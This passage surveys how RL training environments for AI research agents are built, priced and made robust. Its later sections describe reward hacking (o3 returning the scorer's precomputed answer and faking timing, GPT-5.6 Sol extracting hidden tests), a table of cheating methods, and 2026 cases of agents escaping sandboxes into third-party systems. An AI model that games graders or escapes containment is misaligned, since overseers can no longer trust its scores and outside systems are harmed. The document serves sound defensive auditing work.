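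In one environment, a simulated humanoid robot has to choose its next foothold on rough terrain. Opus 5 scored 0.15, 0.33 and 0.58 in its three sessions. In the second session, it rated each foothold by the average of several good continuations instead of the single best one. In the third, it found that some of these continuations were physically impossible, excluded them, and went back to using the single best one. An agent with only one session would get no practice at questioning an earlier decision like this.

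At least one model beat the reproduced baseline in 68 of the 120 environments, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it in 65. The baselines that models beat were often weak, with a median score of 0.46, compared with 0.76 for those that no model beat. Either the paper's method didn't help much on the simplified task or the reproducer implemented it poorly, but it's impossible to tell which from the scores. In 22 of the 480 series of sessions, a model accessed held-out material or another run's graded record, according to the records. Excluding these series barely changes the medians.

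### Builders from several model families

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, describe a similar pipeline from Princeton University, which produced 1,000 environments from a pool of 124,816 papers without human review. Agents reproduce a paper's method, design the task, package it and verify it in nine passes. The pipeline rotates between GPT, Claude, MiniMax and GLM models so that errors one model tends to miss are less likely to remain. In 37% of the environments, agents in a later pass rejected earlier work and sent it back.

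The two pipelines protect against different errors. RSI-Forge's reproducer has no access to the first implementation, but it is the same model that wrote that implementation. In *Scientist World*, a different model may check the work, but all builders share one workspace, so existing work can influence them. Having a model from another developer reproduce the method without access to the first implementation would combine both protections, and should be affordable because reproduction uses few tokens.

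Lu and colleagues also shrink experiments to save compute, and construction takes a median of 0.4 GPU-hours per paper. One environment tests whether a transformer can train without normalization layers, but it uses a version of the ImageNet image collection with only 50 classes. On ten of the environments that need less compute, AI agents beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they had its code and in 74% when they didn't. As Wang, Yi and colleagues note about their own tasks, beating a method at reduced scale doesn't establish an advance on the original problem.

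Unlike the RSI-Forge team, Lu and colleagues trained a model. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 examples of research ideas from stronger agents, then used GRPO on 1,500 ideas with measured results. To test the model, they had it propose ideas for ten new papers and had GPT-5.6 Sol implement those ideas. On a scale where 0 matches the reproduced method and 100 is the average size of the frontier models' gains or losses, its median score rose from 41 to 84 after imitation and to 106 after GRPO. About two thirds of the gain came from imitation. The test covered only ten papers, but it is some evidence that training on automatically built environments can improve a model's choice of ideas.

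Pipelines can produce even more environments by making several tasks from one source. *POSEIDON* (2026) reports 97,659 environments from 7,110 scientific code repositories, or about 14 per repository, created partly by modifying individual steps of a workflow. Its repair loop recovered 49.4% of the environments that failed the first check. Fourteen variants of one workflow probably offer less variety than 14 papers, so a buyer should ask for the number of sources as well as environments.

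### Starting from datasets

*ML-AutoResearch* uses public datasets, unlike the synthetic-sandbox approach mentioned earlier, which creates artificial contests. GPT-5 first lists 1,000 machine-learning topics, then proposes a task, a metric and a dataset for each. The pipeline searches Hugging Face for the dataset and drops the topic if it finds no close match, which removed 86 topics. For the rest, GPT-5 uses a few example rows to write the instructions, a simple baseline and the grading script.

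GPT-5 then attempts the task. If the attempt produces an error or the grader returns no finite number, GPT-5 either repairs the code using the error log or starts again. It uses both methods because repairing every time tends to preserve a flawed design and restarting every time discards useful work. After these rounds, 555 of the 914 candidates ran successfully.

This test is much weaker than RSI-Forge's. It shows that a task runs, but not that the grader measures the right thing or that a better solution exists. In the published example, the agent has to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. The grader uses a public set of questions, and the baseline script loads the same set with its answers. An agent could copy the answers into its submission and get a perfect score.

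GPT-5 next produced about 34,000 transcripts of attempts at the 555 tasks. It beat the baseline in every attempt on 175 tasks and in some attempts on 185. On another 123 it produced valid solutions but never beat the baseline, and on the remaining 72 it never produced a valid solution. The most effective filter kept only transcripts that beat the baseline. Removing transcripts longer than 32,768 tokens as well left about 17,000 for training. The student model's training data therefore has no demonstrations for the 195 tasks on which GPT-5 never beat the baseline, which are the hardest third of the set.

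The students were Qwen3 models trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The table shows their average scores over three runs on MLGym, the 13-task benchmark described earlier, and on MLAgentBench.

| Model size | MLGym, before → after | MLAgentBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.911 → 0.963 | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 → 0.973 | 0.044 → 0.215 |
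| 14 billion | 0.929 → 0.984 | 0.126 → 0.420 |

The MLGym gains range from 5.7% to 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the gains were 4.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The MLAgentBench scores vary a lot; the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.43, 0.22 and 0 in its three runs.

Much of the improvement comes from submitting a valid solution at all. The 8-billion-parameter model did so in 21 of 39 MLGym runs before training and in 38 afterwards. Untrained models often repeated the same ineffective edit until they ran out of steps, and training largely fixed this. The gain is useful, but it is closer to basic competence with the tools than to research skill.

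Some of the scores are also suspicious. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, the trained 8-billion-parameter model has two valid runs out of three, with a mean accuracy of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.577, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the image-captioning results fit scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.28. *ML-AutoResearch* also lists several CIFAR-10 accuracies of exactly 1.0000 in its comparisons of training data. An agent is unlikely to classify all 10,000 test images correctly, or write captions that match the reference wording perfectly, without using the answers.

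The paper doesn't discuss these results, so it is unclear whether the students learned to copy answers from GPT-5's transcripts or found the answers themselves. The filter would not prevent copying, because copied answers beat any baseline.

### What the building model passes on

Automation makes environments cheaper and extends them to fields where a laboratory has no experts. But the model that builds them determines what counts as a reasonable simplification, a valid grader and a solvable task, so it can repeat one mistake across hundreds of environments. If it regularly leaves the test labels visible, for example, agents trained on the collection learn to use the labels instead of solving the tasks.

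The building model's abilities also limit the supply of environments. RSI-Forge rejects a paper if Opus 5 can't reproduce its method well enough to beat the starting solution, and *ML-AutoResearch* rejects a task if GPT-5 can't get it to run. The most difficult research is therefore the most likely to be missing. A solver can still surpass the builder, because the score rewards any better solution, including ones the builder didn't find. Imitation is more restrictive, since the student trains only on what its teacher managed to do.

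The RSI-Forge results show no sign that solvers have an advantage on environments built by a model from their own family, which they could have if, for instance, they were better at guessing what the instructions mean. Opus 5 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol both on the environments built by Opus (0.800 to 0.761) and on the 30 built by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.784 to 0.736).

Li and colleagues report that methods for checking correctness are well established, while checks for diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real problem are less developed. The experts' ratings of RSI-Forge fit this pattern. Programs can test whether a grader runs and gives repeatable scores, so limited expert time is better spent checking whether the task leaves room for progress after one idea, whether the simplified version still contains the hard part of the research, and which shortcuts the model that built the environment may have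 missed.

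## Setting difficulty and keeping training affordable

An environment can run correctly and leave room for a better solution but still be useless for training a particular model. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when its rollouts all fail or all pass, because none scores above or below the group's average. Those rollouts cost as much as any others, and in a research task each one may involve training a model.

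### Pass rates that leave something to learn

Suppose each rollout succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^64

which is about 73% for a pass rate of 2% and about 6% for 0.1%. The table adds the share of groups of eight in which every rollout gets the same result. Its last column shows how many rollouts it takes on average to see both a success and a failure, using a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

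| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 | Groups of eight with no signal | Rollouts until both outcomes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 73% | 85% | 50 |
| 5% | 96% | 66% | 20 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 43% | 10 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 1% | 3 |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 6% | 4 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 43% | 10 |

If a rollout takes one GPU-hour, getting one successful rollout to compare with the failures takes about 50 GPU-hours at a 2% pass rate and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

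Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Requiring only one success is a rough test. With 64 rollouts per task, a builder would keep about 730 of 1,000 tasks with a 2% pass rate, but also about 60 of 1,000 tasks with a 0.1% pass rate.

When no attempt passes, the task may be hard or it may be impossible, for instance if the instructions leave out a file the solver needs. One founder's remedy was a blind solve, in which another person attempts the task without having seen the solution. If that person succeeds, the task is feasible and may be worth keeping for later. A blind solve is quick for a small coding task but could take a specialist days for a research task.

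The interviewees also wanted a spread of difficulties. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the 0% tasks become learnable after the model has trained on the others. This presumably works only if the tasks share skills, which another interviewee asked for. Once a task reaches a pass rate of about 70%, the builder might retire it, because the model has much less left to gain from it than at 30%. The table alone doesn't justify that cutoff, since only 6% of groups give no signal at either pass rate.

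A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains models to use tools, had DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt each candidate task eight times and kept only tasks with a pass rate above 0 and below 80%. It then trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, for which the same tasks may be far harder. Before reinforcement learning, *ProgAgent* trained these models to imitate transcripts from a stronger model, which reduces this mismatch. Pass rates also change as the model improves, so the builder has to keep updating them. The training rollouts provide the new rates without extra runs.

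### Getting a signal from hard tasks

DAPO samples new groups to replace those it discards until the batch is full, but the discarded rollouts still cost money. *Where Groups Split* (2026) instead tries to predict which tasks will produce mixed results before spending rollouts on them. Its method improved training on mathematics and logic problems with small models, where each attempt is cheap. Good predictions would save far more on research tasks, but they may not be as accurate there.

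Partial credit makes hard tasks more informative. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding model on 1,700 tasks from their employer, the data supplier Surge AI. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the model's work passed, so passing 3 out of 12 earned 0.25. In tasks that modified existing software, breaking anything that worked before reduced the reward to zero. With partial credit, GRPO can favour the rollout that came closest even if none in the group completes the task.

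In machine-learning engineering, a weak model's script often crashes before it produces anything to score. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) gives these scripts partial credit. It uses a frozen copy of the model to insert print statements into each script, such as one reporting that the data had loaded. A script that fails completely gets −10, and each message it prints adds 0.1. A script that produces a valid submission gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1, so partial credit can't match a working solution. The copy is frozen because the model in training could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the work.

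A builder can also make a task easier by completing part of it for the model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does this for mathematics by starting the model partway through a reference solution. For paper replication, the builder could provide a workspace with the data already prepared and the baseline running. But the model gets no practice at the completed steps, so the builder would have to withdraw the help as the pass rate rises.

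### Shrinking the experiments

Tests for ordinary software usually finish in seconds. In machine-learning engineering, the agent often has to train a model to evaluate its code, and it may do this many times per rollout. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* describes SandMLE, a method from Meta for making this practical. On 60 contests from MLE-bench, running a solution once took 196 seconds on average. SandMLE trains with groups of four rollouts and up to 20 steps per rollout, so a single group could need 4.4 hours of running time on these contests.

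Most of that time depends on the amount of data, which averages about 4 million samples per contest. Using a small part of each dataset would be faster, but the scores would no longer be comparable with the human leaderboard. SandMLE instead uses the 60 contests as templates for new, artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 samples each.

Language-model agents build each task in four steps. One agent reduces a contest to its basic structure, moves it to a different subject, adds a difficulty and chooses a hidden rule that determines the correct answers. A second writes a program that generates the data and runs several baseline methods, whose scores become the medal thresholds. A third writes the grader, and a fourth writes the instructions. An automatic check then discards any task whose thresholds are in the wrong order or whose gold threshold is no better than a random submission. Of 1,200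 initial tasks, 912 remained, and 848 became training tasks.

In one case, a contest on recognizing animals in photographs became a task on classifying road damage from a moving vehicle. The new task has 147 artificial images with increasing motion blur, and the labels depend on properties such as contrast and the share of edge pixels. A gold medal requires a score of 0.68 and a silver 0.55. Small datasets make scores noisy. If 50 of the images were used for testing, a classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so luck could sometimes lift a solution past a threshold.

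Execution became more than 13 times faster, averaging 14 seconds, and the 4.4 hours above fell to 19 minutes. The reward adds up points for milestones: up to 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and further amounts for beating the median and reaching bronze, silver and gold. A valid, correctly formatted submission therefore earns 0.4 if it is below the median, 0.7 with bronze and 1.0 with gold. The largest model won medals in 27.3% of test contests with this reward, compared with 13.6% with a version that rewarded only format and gold.

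The test was MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 easiest contests in MLE-bench and uses real data. The reported gains of 20.3 to 66.9% are SandMLE's improvement over a model trained to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the 60 original contests. The table gives the medal rates as numbers of contests.

| Model size | Untrained | Imitation only | SandMLE only | Imitation, then SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
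| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The 66.9% gain amounts to two extra medals and the 20.3% gain to one. The improvement appears at all three sizes, which makes pure luck less likely, but 22 contests are too few to measure how large it is.

The trained models also improved under some harnesses they hadn't trained with. The 14-billion-parameter model went from two medals to five under AIRA and from six to seven under AIDE. The 30-billion-parameter model went from four to six under AIRA but stayed at three under AIDE. On 62 contests from MLE-Dojo, the larger model's average leaderboard score rose by 32.4% with that benchmark's own harness, while the smaller model's score under AIDE barely changed (37.7 to 37.9). Some of what the models learned seems not to depend on the harness, but a buyer should test with the harness the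 model will use.

### How slow experiments lose out

Shorter experiments also reduce the bias toward fast methods that arises when running times vary. To keep expensive machines busy, many training systems update the model as soon as enough results arrive instead of waiting for the slowest, so results from quick experiments dominate the updates. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model this way on a text-classification contest, it settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in less than a second but scored lower than slower methods.

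Their explanation starts from the number of results that each kind of action returns. If action x has probability π(x) and takes time Δt_x, then in a period T the system collects about

n_x = π(x) × T / Δt_x

results. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose a one-minute script and a ten-minute script. In an hour, this formula gives 30 results from the fast script and three from the slow one. If the fast script has an advantage of +0.5 and the slow one +2, their total contributions to the update are 15 and 6. The model moves more towards the fast script, although the slow one is much better.

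The correction multiplies each result's contribution by its running time. The totals become 15 and 60, which restores the 1-to-4 ratio between the advantages. With it, the agent found better solutions that took longer to run, such as gradient boosting. Its average running time still fell during training, so the correction only partly removed the drift.

The formula assumes that the two scripts share the machines' time equally. If each machine instead started a newly chosen script whenever it finished the last one, both scripts would finish equally often in the long run, and the correction would favour the slow one too much. Time limits and updates made before the slow results arrive would still cause a bias, but its size would depend on the training system. A builder should therefore compare how often the agent starts slow experiments with how often their results reach an update. The correction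 also amplifies failures, so a script that crashes after ten minutes counts ten times as much against the agent's choice as one that crashes after one minute.

Some builders want the agent to prefer quick experiments. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* subtracts a charge for time from each reward:

adjusted reward = reward − ρ × running time

where ρ is an estimate, from past attempts, of how much reward a good agent earns per second. If ρ is 0.01, a script that scores 0.5 in 5 seconds gets 0.45, while one that scores 0.7 in 60 seconds gets 0.1. This rule has an obvious loophole. A script that crashes on its first line uses almost no time, so it could get a better adjusted reward than an honest attempt. The method therefore charges every failed script for the full time limit and adds a penalty of 10.

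On MLE-bench Lite, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this rule scored 19.2% better on average than one trained on performance alone, excluding the most and least favourable contests. Both models had the same total time, which suits an agent that works quickly. In one contest, the model trained with the rule chose logistic regression, which took 5 seconds and had a smaller error than the other model's gradient-boosted trees, which took 13.

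Logistic regression was a poor choice in one study and a good one in the other, so a fixed preference for fast or slow methods would be a mistake. The time penalty should reflect the researcher's real situation. A penalty based on short contests would probably discourage an agent from running the day-long experiments that some research questions need.

### Keeping experiments at full size

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps tasks at their original scale but lets the model learn before an attempt ends. Its agent works on real Kaggle contests for up to 12 hours with one H200 GPU, so waiting for the end of each attempt would make updates rare. The method instead treats everything the agent does between two experimental results as a window with its own reward. The reward ranges from −1 for an error the agent caused to about 2 for a gold-level result, with 0.2 added if the result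 is better than the previous one or subtracted if it is worse.

The method doesn't compare rollouts in a group, so it avoids groups with no signal. But without a group baseline, a contest in which the model always wins gold still produces large positive rewards, and training keeps reinforcing what the model can already do. Using windows also makes the speed of experiments matter again. In 12 hours, an attempt with ten-minute experiments produces 72 windows, while one with two-hour experiments produces six. Each window has equal weight in the update, so attempts with quick experiments would have more influence unless the builder limits the number of windows per attempt.

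The trained model won medals in 72.7% of the MLE-bench Lite contests, compared with 37.9% before training. In Claude Code, a different harness, the rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%. These gains are much larger than SandMLE's, but they don't show that full-size experiments are better for training, because Du and colleagues started with a newer and stronger model and first trained it to imitate a large collection of successful transcripts. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model with the same GPU budget, one on many small tasks and the other on fewer full-size ones, and test both at full size.

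### What a task costs in compute

The cost of the rollouts also determines how much a laboratory should spend on making each task good. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, made an influential estimate for Mechanize, a company that builds environments:

- a rollout uses 500,000 tokens, which cost $7.50 at $15 per million;
- a group of 64 rollouts, as in DeepSeek-R1, costs $480;
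- five uses of the task, across research and production runs, cost $2,400.

The token price is what customers paid for xAI's Grok 4 at the time. The rollout length was a forecast, since Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per task in August 2025 and expected five times as many a year later. Mechanize argued that using a $100 task with $2,400 of compute makes little sense, and predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Mechanize would benefit if laboratories believed this, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

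Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the direction but thought the predicted spending on an average environment was perhaps ten or more times too high. In the discussion of his post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argued that API prices include a mark-up and could easily be three times what a company pays for compute, and that many training tasks are smaller than Mechanize assumed. He roughly estimated that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1. He conceded that the gap between his estimate and Mechanize's is considerably smaller for the hardest software tasks.

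Greenblatt also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on reinforcement-learning compute, because companies have an established process for buying more compute but can't produce more good environments as quickly. Barber and Denain cite figures consistent with this estimate, including a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. The comparison is only a rough check, because the figures are for different companies and research compute includes much more than reinforcement learning.

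The disagreement affects practical decisions. Suppose a $200 review reduces the chance that a task is unusable from 30% to 10%. If a bad task wastes $2,400 of compute, the review saves $480 on average and is worth buying. If the mark-up is a factor of three and the task wastes only $800, the review saves $160 and costs more than it saves. (This counts only the wasted compute. A bad task that teaches the model to cheat does more damage.)

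Mechanize's estimate also leaves out the cost of running experiments, which can be the largest part of the total for research tasks. The table uses the same 320 rollouts (64 × 5) and an assumed GPU price of $2 per hour.

| Experiments in each rollout | GPU-hours for 320 rollouts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 14 seconds, as in SandMLE | 25 | $51 |
| 20 runs of 196 seconds, as in the original contests | 349 | $697 |
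| 12 hours on one GPU, the limit in *MLExpert* | 3,840 | $7,680 |

Running experiments at SandMLE's scale adds little to the cost of the tokens. When each rollout takes 12 hours, however, the experiments cost more than three times Mechanize's entire cost estimate, so groups of 64 rollouts are unrealistic for such tasks.

Screening is expensive for the same reason. Testing one candidate task with 64 rollouts costs as much as using it once for training. A builder can avoid most of that cost by stopping as soon as the task has produced both a success and a failure, which takes about ten rollouts on average at a pass rate of 10%. Only tasks that keep failing need all 64.

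### From small experiments to large ones

Training on small tasks is worthwhile only if what the model learns also works on large ones. SandMLE gives some direct evidence that it does. Its training stopped any script after 90 seconds, while the test contests allowed four hours, and the trained models still won more medals. The largest model also kept improving when given up to 30 steps, compared with 20 in training. With more than 30, it did worse because the history no longer fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take into account) and it began to repeat itself.

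Mehta and colleagues tested a larger jump in task length. None of their training tasks was as long as those in SWE-Marathon, a benchmark in which agents spend up to ten hours building complete software systems. The model completed one of the 20 projects before training and five afterwards. Each project was run only once, so chance could explain part of that gain, and the study comes from a supplier testing its own product. But the model also improved on five other benchmarks, and its gain across the three independent task sets released after the training data was collected is statistically significant (p = 0.004).

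Mehta and colleagues compared transcripts from before and after training and found that the trained model implemented the whole specification, wrote tests based on the requirements and kept track of what had to keep working. The original model already had most of the knowledge it needed. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. Habits like these should be useful in projects of any length, including long experiments. Faraday's trials with up to eight hours and eight GPUs also suggest that an agent trained on short attempts can keep working at a larger scale.

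Judgement about the experiments themselves may carry over less well. An agent working with 150 images does best by avoiding overfitting, and can try 20 ideas in five minutes. With 4 million images, the best method may be one that would have failed on the small set, and each idea may take a day to test. The agent then has to choose which ideas to test, notice early that a run is going wrong, and save its progress in case of a crash. A model trained on 14-second experiments has had no reason to learn these skills, because it had time to try everything.

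A task author could recreate some of this pressure on a small scale by limiting the agent to three training runs per attempt, even if each takes only 14 seconds, so that it has to think about which experiments are most informative. Such a limit can't teach the agent how results change with scale, so some tasks would also have to score its chosen method on a larger model, as Bakouch proposes for the speedrun. The reward would then depend on whether the agent had correctly predicted, from experiments on a small model alone, what would still work on the larger one.

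## Preventing cheating and containing the agent

A grader checks only part of what a task's author wants, and training reinforces whatever passes the check. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Research tasks offer many opportunities to cheat because the agent writes and runs its own code for hours, often on the machine that measures the result and sometimes with access to the internet, where the answer may be. In 2026, some agents left their environments and broke into other organizations' computers, so builders also have to consider which systems an agent could reach in pursuit of a high score.

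### Scoring without doing the research

The table lists five ways to get a high score on a research task without doing the research.

| What the agent does | How it shows | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the test answers or a later version of the code | Commands that open files outside the task; near-perfect scores; code that matches the published solution | Keep answers on another machine; delete later versions; block web pages that contain the solution |
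| Alters the timing or the scorer | Impossible speeds; edits to shared software; a different score on a fresh machine | Run and time the submission from a process that the agent's code can't change |
| Tunes to noise | Many submissions with tiny differences; gains that vanish on new data | Limit feedback from the test; use a second held-out test for the final score |
| Hard-codes the expected result | Runs that end too soon; output that stays the same when the input changes | Change the data during grading |
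| Selects favourable runs | More runs in the log than in the write-up; lower scores when someone repeats the run | Fix the number of runs in advance; let the grader repeat them |

An environment author who resets a project to an earlier state can easily overlook the later versions of the code, which the repository usually keeps in its history. One interviewee warned Barber and Denain that a model may retrieve the finished solution from there unless the author deletes those versions.

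An agent can tamper with the scorer when its code runs inside the scoring program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast GPU code. The scorer had already computed the correct answer for comparison, and o3's program found and returned that answer. The program also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the code appeared correct and almost instantaneous. A builder can prevent this by running the submission separately, timing it from outside, and computing the correct answer only after the submission finishes.

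The speedrun environment of Jin and colleagues protects the data settings and loss function described earlier, as well as the masks that control what text a language model can use when it predicts a word. Without the masks, the model could read the word it is supposed to predict and reach a very low loss without learning anything. Such protection works only for the parts the author expected an agent to change.

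Tuning to noise is harder to recognize in a log because each step looks like normal research. Suppose an agent submits 50 variants of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, to a test with 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the 50 would score about 82.8% on average if their errors were independent. The gain would be smaller in practice, because variants of one classifier make many of the same mistakes, and it would disappear on new test data.

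New test data may not expose an agent that trains the same program ten times and reports only the best run, because the chosen model may really be better than the other nine. The grader has to run the training again to find out that the method doesn't normally produce a model that good.

In paper replication, the agent often has information about what the result should look like and can write the expected numbers into the script that draws the figure. A grader can test for this by shuffling the labels in the training data. If the script still draws the same learning curve, the curve doesn't come from the data.

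### How often frontier models cheated

In METR's tests, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. On RE-Bench, the seven research-engineering tasks described earlier, the rate was at least 30%, more than 43 times as high. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. METR thinks this is probably because the agent could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

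o3 sometimes identified its own behavior as cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether a hack it had planned followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR used to test them. o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts, including 14 of the 20 in which the prompt presented the work as scientific research with real consequences. Builders therefore can't rely on instructions to make up for a weak grader.

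These findings concern a model from 2025, but a year later cheating was frequent enough to make one of METR's measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

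| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about such a capable model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believes the model isn't significantly ahead of the state of the art.

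METR could calculate all three figures because it had already identified the cheating. But in a training run, if the grader counts a cheating attempt as a success, the update makes similar cheating more likely.

### Why a clean trial run proves little

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found it hard to make models cheat by training them with weak graders. The researchers created about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate loophole in the graders, and included hints from which a model could work out the loophole. They then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. Across many training set-ups, the models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for any.

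EleutherAI next fine-tuned larger models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally good at finding loopholes, but GPT-OSS used them much more readily. When the prompt told them to look for loopholes, both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

A small training run that produces no cheating is therefore weak evidence that an environment is safe. The laboratory will probably train a different model, which may be more capable and more inclined to cheat. METR's results suggest that frontier models have this inclination, and METR suspects they acquired it in earlier training.

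### Auditing an environment

An audit should begin with an attack on the grader, before any training. The builder submits the untouched starting solution, an empty file and one deliberate cheat of each kind in the first table, and verifies that each gets the score it deserves. This also tests the checks themselves, which were often faulty in RSI-Forge. The builder then explicitly tells a strong agent to look for more exploits. The explicit instruction is necessary because, when the prompt didn't mention loopholes, EleutherAI's Qwen model didn't use most of the ones it could find. The agent should also attack each repaired version, because a repair can create a new loophole. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes many rounds.

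Once training starts, the grader should rerun submissions from a clean state, as PaperBench does. The grader copies only the permitted files into a fresh sandbox, runs them and compares the new score with the original. A large difference points to an altered scorer, leftover files or a lucky run. Copied solutions and hard-coded answers pass this check because they work just as well the second time. If experiments take hours, the builder could rerun only the highest-scoring submissions and a random sample of the rest.

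Someone also has to read rollouts, starting with those that score highest. METR did this for RE-Bench and then read every o3 run on the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. It found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored high. On tasks graded only as pass or fail, METR had another model flag suspicious transcripts for people to review.

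Each method missed cases that the other found. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the search among high scores found three cases of cheating and the monitoring model found four. Two cases appeared in both sets, so five were known in total. If the two methods worked independently, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which leaves one case undetected. The true total could well be higher, because the estimate rests on very few cases and both methods would probably miss a subtle one. A builder should therefore also read some randomly chosen rollouts. If 1% of rollouts involve cheating, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

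Finally, a second grader can expose cheating that nobody anticipated. EleutherAI scores the same submissions with a weak grader and a secure one, and tracks the gap between their scores. For an image classifier, the second grader could use photographs from a different source. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stays flat, the model is probably exploiting something. But many of the gaps EleutherAI found came from ordinary bugs that the weak grader's tests missed, not from cheating. The builder should fix these tests too, since they reward wrong answers. The second grader must stay out of training, or the model could learn to exploit it as well.

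When an audit finds cheating, METR suggests repairing the grader rather than penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects. It warns that the penalty also encourages cheating the monitor can't detect. If the model has already learned the exploit, the builder could return to weights saved before it did. This wastes some training but is safer, especially if the cheating could spread to other behaviour.

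For the same reason, METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, because such training could teach a model to conceal its plans. If a later model shows much less cheating, METR would want to know whether it cheats less or hides it better.

### Is a judge harder to game than a metric?

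The judge that Falck and colleagues built for Replica assesses the whole rollout after it ends, while a fixed metric is based only on the final number. The judge would probably detect the o3 hack described above, because o3's code included a comment explaining the trick.

How reliable the judge has to be depends on what honest work would earn. In the invented Replica example, an honest attempt scored 0.74, and a faked figure scored 0.22 if the judge noticed and 0.92 if it didn't. If the judge notices a share d of the fakes, the average reward for faking is

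0.92 − 0.70d

Faking earns less than honest work if the judge detects more than 26% of fakes. On a harder task where honest work scores only 0.40, the judge has to detect more than 74%. A judge that detects enough fakes to discourage cheating on easy tasks may therefore still encourage it on hard ones.

A judge also lets an agent cheat in a new way, by learning to write whatever convinces the judge. METR expects this problem in any reinforcement learning that relies on a judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments already showed signs of it. It may also be harder to fix than a faulty metric, such as a timer that an engineer can correct, because a judge's slight bias is hard to notice.

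The claim that judges are harder to game is therefore plausible for crude tampering but doubtful for persuasion. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks with each kind of grader and have people count how often it cheats. When a result can be measured, a builder can use a metric to set the score and a judge only to cancel it, as RSI-Forge does for submissions that break the rules. An agent can still try to hide a violation, but it can't raise its score by impressing the judge.

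### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had meant them to stay inside the sandbox. The isolation had a software flaw, and the missing guardrails might have restrained the models once they were outside.

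The next escape, on 20 September, happened during a harmless task in a training run. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and questioned a public chatbot. This resembles reading the test answers, but the agent looked for them on a third party's system.

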